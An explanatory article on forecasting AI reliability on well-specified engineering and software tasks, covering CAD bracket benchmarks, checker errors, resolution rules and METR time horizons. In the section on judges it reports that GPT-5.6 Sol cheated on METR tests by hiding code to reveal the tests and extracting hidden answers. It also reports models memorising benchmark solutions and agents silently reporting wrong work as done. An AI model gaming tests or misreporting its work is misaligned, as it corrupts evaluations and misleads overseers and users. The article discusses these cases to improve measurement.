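# Forecasting when AI systems will reliably complete well-specified engineering and design tasks

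## What is being forecast

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work, and how likely that is by a given year. Many of these forecasts concern engineering and design, partly because people can check the results, for example by testing whether a program works or whether a machine part bends under its load. The systems run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They now write software, draw parts in computer-aided design (CAD) programs and simulate those parts.

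Two forecasters who agree on the evidence can still give dates many years apart because they are forecasting different events. One might mean the first time a system completes a hard task correctly, while the other means the point when a manufacturer stops double-checking the system's work. Some of the disagreement disappears once both specify which event they mean.

### A bracket, a port and a product decision

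A task is well specified when someone fixes its inputs, requirements and test of success before the work starts. For *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) wrote 466 engineering briefs for AI systems. One is for a titanium bracket that joins an accessory to a jet engine. The bracket must be a single solid piece that weighs no more than 1 kg, fits inside a box of 203 by 152 by 102 mm, and bolts to the engine casing through four holes in a stated pattern. Under each of four stated loads, the stress must not exceed 633 megapascals, the metal's strength divided by a safety factor of 1.5, and the hole for the accessory's pin must move by no more than 1 mm. The bracket must not buckle under less than twice the load that squeezes it hardest.

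The test is a finite-element simulation. Software divides the finished shape into a mesh of small pieces, calculates how they respond to the load, and compares the resulting stresses and movements with the limits in the brief. The bracket passes if it meets those limits, so nobody has to judge whether it is good. Many different shapes can meet the same limits, and Son and colleagues criticize older CAD tests for scoring a design by its likeness to one reference shape.

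The brief also tells the designer to minimize mass, but that instruction alone doesn't define success the way a limit such as "1 kg or less" does. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) poses a similar problem, in which an AI system receives the supports, the forces and the available space, and must produce an aluminum part with a safety factor between 2 and 5 and as little volume as possible. A forecaster can judge whether a part meets the safety factor requirement, but can only rank parts by volume until someone sets a target.

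Writing a specification that leaves nothing open is harder than it looks. A workshop would want tolerances for the bracket, meaning how far each dimension may stray from its stated value. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) grades AI-designed parts against published tolerance bands, but at least one of its 13 tasks was still ambiguous. The task describes a plain L-shaped bracket on a 60 by 40 mm base with a wall 8 mm thick, and it is unclear whether the wall stands inside the 40 mm or outside it. The grading program required a part 40 mm deep, while the engineer who audited the results read the same words as 48 mm. That task accounted for ten of the fourteen cases in which the engineer and the program disagreed.

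*From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026) describes a case where no load is given. Its system starts from an image of an L-bracket, classifies it as a domestic shelf bracket and assumes a load of 200 newtons, about 20 kg, based on typical shelving practice. That is a reasonable guess that a human engineer might well make, but the simulation that follows can only confirm that the bracket holds 200 newtons, not that 200 newtons is the right load. In a well-specified task, somebody has already worked out such numbers, so a forecast about these tasks excludes that work, which can be a large part of the job. Son and colleagues rank their sources from A+, where a published standard supplies every number, down to C, where the source offers only a framing and they had to assemble the numbers themselves.

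A software task comparable to the bracket is porting a working program to another language, where the AI system's new version must pass every test that the old one passes. These tests are usually quick and inexpensive to run, so the system can run them itself, find what broke and try again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from early 2026 on software engineering (SWE), says that AI systems are especially good at writing drop-in replacements for existing software. It attributes their strength on easily checked work to this loop of testing and repair.

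Deciding what product to build is a different sort of problem. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, an essay by the founder of the log-analysis company Scalyr, describes one such decision. Midway through the company's development, its largest customer left and new ones were hard to find. After months of discussion, the team concluded that its real advantage was processing large volumes of data quickly and cheaply, which it had treated as a minor detail, and it spent several years building on that. No one could have written a test for this decision in advance. The essay also argues that large projects do not divide cleanly into separate tasks, because an engineer who finishes one piece learns things that change the next. The evidence is one engineer's career, but if the argument holds, adding up forecasts for tasks will not produce a forecast for jobs.

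### Agents, checkers and silent failures

An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor, a CAD program or a simulator. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), the model reads simulation results as text and writes short files that set the dimensions of up to three new designs. Ordinary software then builds the shapes, simulates them and scores them, and the next round begins. A forecast has to specify which tools the agent gets, because the answer depends on them. In tests by Rodrigues and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 46% of attempts right in a single pass and 62% when it could see measurements of its part and revise.

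A checker is the test suite, simulation, measurement or human reviewer that decides whether a result is correct. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a checker that researchers use to compare systems. Checkers sometimes pass incorrect results and fail correct ones. When Rodrigues and colleagues tightened their checker, 18 of 519 verdicts changed from pass to fail. Son and colleagues report two structural designs that were well within the limits for movement and buckling but failed because the checking program could not find their mass in the submission. Much real work has no automatic checker, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) concede about their own test tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

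Reliability is the share of attempts at a defined kind of task that end in a correct result, under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to cover consistency (whether repeated attempts give the same outcome), robustness (whether the agent still performs well after small changes in wording or tools), predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad the failures are). It treats all four as separate from the average success rate.

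An average success rate can hide differences in reliability. Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of attempts at a set of brackets. Agent A always gets the same four-fifths right and the rest wrong, while agent B has an 80% chance on every bracket. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency of outcome as the average, over all tasks, of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on one task. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. A firm could use agent A by giving its own staff the brackets that A gets wrong, but it would have to check all of agent B's work. An average also hides how severe the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, reports that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic.

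A silent failure is a wrong result that the agent reports as finished and correct. A crash in CAD code is obvious, but a bracket with bolt holes a few millimeters out of place looks fine on the screen, and the mistake may surface only when somebody tries to fit it. Rodrigues and colleagues found that agents working in a single pass failed silently in 14.1% of attempts. The figure fell to 3.2% when the agent had to see measurements of the finished part before declaring the job done.

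A bottleneck is the step or ability that currently most limits success on the whole task. *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay from One Useful Thing, says that "a system is only as functional as its worst components." In its example, an AI system redid twelve large medical reviews in two days, which would have taken people about twelve years. The job still needed a person because the system could not email the original researchers to ask for unpublished data. Similarly, an agent that draws excellent brackets will fail every brief if it cannot mark the face on which the load acts.

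### Four events that forecasts confuse

"AI can design a bracket" might refer to any of these:

| Event | What it means for the bracket |
|---|---|
| First success | An agent produces one bracket that passes, perhaps after many tries |
| Success half the time | Across many briefs of this kind, one attempt in two passes |
| Dependable success | Nearly every attempt passes, at a rate that someone fixed beforehand, and silent failures are rare enough to accept |
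| Adoption by firms | Manufacturers use the agent for brackets that they sell |

A first success is weak evidence of how often an agent will succeed. If an agent gets a bracket right half the time, and each attempt is independent, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but only about a 0.1% chance of succeeding every time. For this reason Rodrigues and colleagues report "any attempt passes" and "every attempt passes" as separate figures. Son and colleagues tested the models of spring 2026 and found that none of 400 first attempts met every requirement in its brief, and one of 400 did so after a round of feedback. When one agent could try each of 50 briefs up to ten times, it produced nine passing designs. Those nine would have supported an announcement that AI can now design parts to an engineering brief, but the announcement would have misled readers about how likely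 the next attempt was to pass.

Succeeding reliably is also much harder than succeeding half the time. Kwa and colleagues measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the tasks on which agents succeed 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those on which they succeed half the time. The Redwood Research essay predicts a far wider gap for easily checked software by the end of 2026, with even odds on jobs that would take a person years or decades, but 90% success only on jobs of hours or days. The reliability needed depends on how much harm a failure would do. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, while someone making a shelf bracket at home can accept a much higher failure rate.

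Adoption is a decision that people make, and it follows a different timeline from capability. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* separates invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (the decision by a person, team or firm to use one) and diffusion (the wider social process through which adoption grows). Narayanan adds, in slides of the same title, that evaluating a model does not show whether a product is useful. Some of the delay has nothing to do with ability. One Useful Thing gives the example of drug discovery, where faster ideas still have to wait for clinical trials and regulators. A jet-engine bracket also has to be certified.

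However, adoption does not have to come last. If a firm can check results cheaply and reliably, it can use an agent that fails half the time by letting it retry until a result passes. Firms that lack such a check may hold off even at 95% success, because they cannot tell which 5% of the results to discard.

### One date or a series of milestones

Many forecasts give a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for one event. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* predicts when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Kwa and colleagues extended their 2025 trend to estimate when AI will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person a month, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The Second Thoughts essay extended the same trend to projects of 100 person-years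 and got about 2035, then added "a few more years" for the step from success half the time to full competence. An engineering firm would care most about that last step, but the years added for it, unlike the extrapolation, are not based on a plotted trend.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that such forecasts rely on rough proxies. Some extrapolate the growth in computing power until it crosses a threshold for automated research, and forecasters choose that threshold mostly by intuition.

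The other way is to forecast an ordered series of milestones, each an observable result showing that agents have overcome a bottleneck or reached a harder level of task. For brackets, the first milestone might be simple parts with every dimension right and almost no silent failures. The next could be a bracket that passes its simulated loads on the first attempt nine times in ten, then an assembly of several parts that does the same, and eventually a machined part that survives the real load on a test rig. The forecaster gives each milestone its own probability by a given year, and can revise the later ones whenever an earlier one is reached or missed. One Useful Thing recommends watching bottlenecks rather than benchmarks, which is close to this approach.

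Milestones also have drawbacks. A firm deciding this year how many designers to train wants a date, which milestones alone don't provide. The predicted order of the milestones may also be wrong, since AI systems are often good at things that people find hard and poor at things that people find easy.

### Why the answer matters

The four events call for different decisions by an engineering firm. A first success might justify a trial. Success half the time makes it worth paying for better checkers, because a good checker makes a mediocre agent usable. Only dependable success, with a known rate of silent failures, justifies cutting back human review. A firm that mistakes a first success for dependable success will have its engineers searching for errors, such as misplaced holes, in work they could have done themselves.

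The answer also bears on how fast AI itself may develop, because much of AI development is engineering. The Redwood Research essay lists the parts that are easy to specify and check: writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise description, building internal tools, and running experiments that a cheap benchmark can score. Most research at AI companies does not fit, since it needs either expensive computing runs or judgment about what to try. The essay therefore expects strong performance on checkable tasks alone to speed up AI development moderately before something else becomes the limit. Even so, its author now puts the chance that AI systems will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from around 15%. AI 2027 expects a superhuman coder to speed up AI progress substantially. If that happens, the trends that forecasters extend for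 brackets and ports would also steepen, and dates extrapolated from today's trends would be too late.

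## Writing a forecast question that can be settled

A forecast about bracket design is useful only if people can later agree on whether it came true. The written procedure for deciding this, which forecasters call a resolution rule, has to specify the set of tasks, the checker, the success rate, the cost, time and human help allowed, and the judge.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) is a good example to start from. Its author picked three tasks from his own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get current agents to do each one. He then forecast when an agent would produce, on its first try, a result good enough for him to use.

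| Task | What agents managed in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied survey data, with two rounds of comments from staff | A draft with so many small errors that he would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
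| Move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to the institute's website | The main text on Substack, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

He based the website forecast partly on the trend in the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. The best agents then succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about six hours, and he expected that length to reach about a day by December. The website would take a person several days. He found no similar trend for the article and relied on judgment.

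Anyone could check these forecasts by asking him, but small differences in wording would still matter. The article's table gives late 2027 for the website, while its text gives late 2027 or early 2028. If two people had bet on the website using the article's date as the deadline, and an agent first succeeded in February 2028, they would disagree about who had won.

### The set of tasks

METR, the research organization where Kwa and colleagues developed the time horizon, tests agents on self-contained software tasks that a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project, so the results do not carry over directly to an employee's daily work.

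The length of task that agents complete reliably can differ greatly from one set of tasks to another. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam contrasts METR's chart with figures that AI companies have released about their own research work. On METR's chart, the best agent of early 2026 succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about four hours. On the companies' work, agents reached 80% only for tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and Naam had raised the OpenAI figure himself to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. The times aren't directly comparable, because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. But dividing METR's four hours by ten gives about 24 minutes, which is still longer than either company's figure.

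The mix of tasks matters within a single company too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents finished research tasks without help: 79% of the time for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If a forecaster asks whether agents will complete most research tasks at OpenAI, the answer depends on how many tasks of each kind are counted. At these rates, agents would complete 68% of a set with four monitoring tasks for every code-writing task, but 36% if the proportions were reversed.

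A forecaster who draws only a few tasks could easily get a misleading sample, even if the tasks are all the same length. METR's agent based on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks near that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks should also be new. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI coding, consists of 500 repairs to public Python projects, and AI companies train their models on much of the same public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions from memory. A forecaster can avoid this by writing a rule for generating tasks and using it only after the agent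 is released.

### The checker

In SWE-bench Verified, an agent is given a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. It changes the code without seeing the tests, and succeeds if every test passes. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138.

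Most of these tasks had tests that rejected correct work. One set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a repair that uses any other name fails. Another task describes one fault in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three because the original repair fixed all three at once.

The faulty tasks make up about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. An agent that fixed everything as described but could not guess the hidden requirements would therefore score at most about 84%. A forecaster who asked in February 2026 when agents would pass 90% was partly asking when they would guess or remember what the tests required. Some agents were already doing this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled release notes that named a parameter the tests required.

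OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. Both reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so there may be more broken tasks among the rest. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* covered the whole set and estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

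An agent scored 80.3% even though 30% of the tasks are broken, partly because some of the broken tasks are too easy. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete repairs pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, and the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

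Both kinds of error fit into one formula. Let *p* be the share of results that are truly correct, *r* the share of correct results that the checker rejects, and *a* the share of wrong results that it accepts. The measured success rate is then

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

If an agent is right 99.9% of the time but the checker rejects 3% of correct brackets, the measured success rate is about 97%, and improving the agent can't raise it above that. A forecast of 99% would fail because of the checker. A checker can also make the measured rate too high. If it accepts every correct result and half of the wrong ones, an agent that is right 80% of the time will have a measured rate of 90%.

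A question that requires a higher success rate needs a more accurate checker. When Rodrigues and colleagues tightened their checker for CAD parts, 3.5% of all verdicts changed from pass to fail. A change that small hardly matters if the question is whether agents succeed half the time, but it is more than three times the total failure rate that a 99% standard allows.

### The success rate and the number of trials

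A required success rate means little without a number of trials. Suppose an agent fails on a fraction *q* of briefs. The chance that it completes *n* independent briefs without a failure is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. An agent with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

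Thirty straight successes therefore show only that the agent succeeds at least about 90% of the time. Showing 99% takes about 300 straight successes, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. If the agent fails once, showing 99% takes 473 trials. Son and colleagues' 466 engineering briefs would be enough to show 99% if the agent made no mistakes, but showing 99.9% would take more than six times as many.

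The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs on one brief often are not. METR, for example, runs each task six times. Six runs on each of 50 briefs make 300 trials, but if the agent always gets the same result on the same brief, they are equivalent to only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 6% rather than 1%.

A strict test can also fail a good agent. An agent that succeeds on 99.5% of briefs meets a 99% standard but has only a 22% chance of getting 300 in a row right. The forecaster has to predict whether an agent will pass the test, and passing is harder than reaching a 99% success rate.

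METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% time horizon. It would need many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Even the 50% horizon is hard to measure precisely, because hard tasks are scarce. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee also quotes David Rein of METR warning that such estimates are very noisy. With an interval that wide, the estimate could not settle whether the model's horizon had passed, say, 24 hours.

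Adding long tasks to a test is expensive if the forecaster wants to measure how long people take to complete them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. A test of bracket design can avoid that cost, because a simulation can check a design even if nobody knows how long a person would take to produce it.

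### Cost, time and human help

An agent with a large budget can run more simulations and try more ideas, so the forecaster has to specify a spending cap. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible to find the budget at which an agent and a human would buy the same improvement. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, a figure it considers very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The break-even budgets ranged from nothing to $3,300, so the best of those agents improves the program more cheaply than an engineer at $1,000 but not at $10,000.

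Time limits have a similar effect. Epoch AI's author needs about two hours to move an article to the two websites. He gave a 10% chance that an agent will manage it by the end of 2026, even if it works extremely slowly. He would presumably have given a lower figure with a two-hour limit.

The time people spend setting up the agent also matters. Epoch AI's author says he could have improved the results by spending more than the 30 to 60 minutes he did. METR adjusts each agent's tools on a small set of practice tasks before running it on the scored tasks, which gives the agent a fair chance without tuning it to the test.

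Human help during the work is easy to leave out of a forecast. The author made about forty comments on the newsletter article over two rounds. That is a lot of editing for an article still described as a first try, but he disclosed it, so readers can allow for it. OpenAI counts only research tasks that agents finish on their own, and by that measure success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Including tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in could only raise the figure.

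People can also help before the agent starts. In METR's speed contest, the agents began with a program that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. The agent that rebuilt Epoch AI's website could see the finished original, although it could not consult the people who designed the economic model. An agent given a bracket that almost passes has a much easier job than one given only the brief.

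Stopping an agent is also a form of help. While one agent was working on Substack, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent an article with garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. The agent didn't click it, but the author was ready to intervene. If he had, someone would have had to decide whether the attempt counted as a failure. It should count as one, because an agent that needs watching saves much less work.

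### The judge

Epoch AI's author judges his own forecasts. He is well placed to say whether he would use a result, and no automatic test could replace his judgment of a newsletter article. But his standards might change by 2028, and another editor might accept an article that he would reject. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people assess the whole result than when a program scores it, so a forecast's outcome can depend on whether a person or a program judges it.

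Judges also need rules for cases that nobody expected. In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

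| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | More than 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

If two forecasters had bet on whether METR would find a horizon of more than 24 hours for this model, without specifying how to treat cheating, both could have claimed to win. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings. At the two doublings a year that Epoch AI's author assumes, that gap equals over two years of progress. The treatment of cheating would also change the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

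METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, and a question citing that rule would have resolved to no. Even that resolution would have been uncertain, because the interval runs to 40 hours and METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. A good resolution rule therefore also covers whether the central estimate is enough, and what happens if the judge publishes a number but does not consider it robust.

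The organization that publishes a score may also stop measuring it or change its method. METR does not test every model, and in March 2026 it corrected an error that had affected its earlier figures. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Anyone who ties a question to a published score should name the version, the date the score will be read, and a backup source.

The judge's independence from the developer also matters. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If money or policy depends on the answer to a question, a judge who can publish without the developer's permission is better.

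### A complete question for the bracket

These choices turn "When will AI design brackets reliably?" into a question that someone can settle. The numbers are examples, and a firm would set its own.

> Will the best AI agent on general sale on December 31, 2028 produce a correct design for each of 300 new titanium bracket briefs, in a test completed by March 31, 2029?

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tasks | A program draws 300 briefs in January 2029 from published ranges of loads, available space, mass limits and bolt patterns. Nobody publishes the briefs before the test. An engineer first designs a passing bracket for each one, to prove that it is possible. |
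| Checker | A fixed simulation program tests stress, movement and buckling, and a second program measures mass, outer size and hole positions against stated tolerances. Before the test, the checker must pass all 300 of the engineer's brackets and reject a copy of each with one deliberate fault. |
| Success rate | All 300 designs pass. The agent may simulate and revise its work, but submits one design per brief. A crash, a refusal or a missed deadline counts as a failure. |
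| Cost and time | The agent may spend up to $50 and two hours per brief, including its own simulations. |
| Human help | The organizers choose the best agent and adjust its tools on 30 separate practice briefs. After that, nobody helps, and any intervention counts as a failure. |
| Judge | Two named engineers with no ties to an AI developer inspect the results and the agent's logs, and a third settles disagreements. Cheating, such as altering the loads in the simulation, counts as a failure. If nobody completes the test by the deadline, the question is void. |

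The probability that the question will resolve yes is lower than the probability that a reliable agent will exist. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the best agent will succeed on 99.9% of such briefs, a 20% chance that it will succeed on 99%, and a 20% chance that it will do much worse. An agent that succeeds on 99.9% of briefs has a 74% chance of passing all 300, and one that succeeds on 99% has about a 5% chance. The forecast should then be 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 45%.

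## Measuring task difficulty and extending the trend

To put a probability on the bracket question, a forecaster has to judge how hard those briefs are for today's agents and how quickly agents are improving. Both judgments need a scale of difficulty. The most widely used scale is the time a skilled person would take to do the task, because METR has measured agents on it since 2025 and has estimated horizons for models going back to 2019.

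### From human working time to a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task consists of written instructions, a place to submit an answer, and a program that scores it (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

METR first hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. About four people attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

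Each agent then attempts every task six times, within limits on time and the amount of text it may process. The agent's speed does not affect the result. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long it can keep working. A task also has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and 300 bracket briefs likewise count as separate tasks.

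Next comes the curve. If *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, METR assumes that

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher *α*, and *β* is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. METR estimates both numbers by logistic regression, the standard method for fitting a curve to successes and failures. METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

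To find the horizon for a success rate *q*, METR sets *p* equal to *q* and solves for *t*:

*t* = 2^((*α* − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))) / *β*).

At 50% the logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. At 80% the logarithm is about 1.39. An agent with *α* = 4.14 and *β* = 0.6 therefore has a 50% horizon of about 120 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. The curve also predicts that the agent will succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

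The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 2^(1.39/*β*). With *β* = 0.6 it is about five, within the range of four to six that Kwa and colleagues found. The ratio for a single agent can be very different, though. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's horizons on METR's older suite were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly eleven. The model's 50% horizon was a record, but its 80% horizon was about level with those of older models.

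Some of that gap may be noise in the estimate of *β*. Alexander Barry, in work for METR, gave all agents the same *β*, and his curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's standard ones. Nguyen and Fithian got the same result. If *β* is the same for all agents, so is the ratio between their 50% and 80% horizons, and the agent with the longest 50% horizon must also have the longest 80% horizon.

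### How fast the horizon has grown

METR plots the horizons of the leading agents against their release dates, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. METR calculates the horizons without using the release dates, so the method does not force the points to lie on a line.

By March 2025 the best horizon had already been doubling fairly steadily, about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. It suggested that this was because agents often had more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. The best agents then had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and METR noted that they still could not reliably do fairly low-skill computer work such as remote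 executive assistance.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which replaced the original suite of 170 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were flawed, changed 53 others and moved to different testing software. It then remeasured 14 models.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
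| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and METR gives none for the period since 2024. The top row barely changes, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. All these figures predate METR's March 2026 correction, so the values have since changed slightly.

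The forecast depends heavily on the starting year. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gives less than fourfold growth in horizons over a year, while using the trend since 2024 gives seventeenfold growth. The choice of tasks has a smaller but still noticeable effect. With mostly the same models, switching to the new suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about 20%. Horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

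Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes facing this choice in January 2026, when the best 50% horizon was about five hours. The long-run pace of slightly under two doublings a year implied a little less than 20 hours by December. Cotra, who now works at METR, suspected that the recent pace was faster and raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March she considered the forecast much too conservative.

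METR compared an exponential curve, which is a straight line on this scale, with a linear one and with a hyperbolic one, which climbs to infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the data cannot rule out a later slowdown. METR notes that tiny differences in the early data lead to very different predictions of where such a curve will level off.

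The best agents are becoming too capable for the existing tests to measure well. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

An update followed on November 20, 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially,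 but models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. METR does rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on that work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

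METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling every seven months. Newsroom America also says the chart showed four months, which is close to the 131-day figure for models since 2023. Anyone who uses a published doubling time should check which years and tasks it covers.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it may be based on two or three people's times or on an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals on horizons by 14%. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since those failures suggest that the tasks take longer than the successful times imply. If every human time were wrong in the same direction by as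 much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time holds up better because its value doesn't change if every human time is too short by the same factor. Every horizon would then be too short by that factor, which on a logarithmic scale moves the whole line but leaves its slope the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, recent agents would get horizons that are too low, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data. An AI system wrote nearly all of the code for the analysis, which is public, so others can check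 it.

A forecaster can put more trust in METR's estimate of the doubling time for a given set of models than in its estimate of any one agent's time horizon.

### Scales that do not start from time

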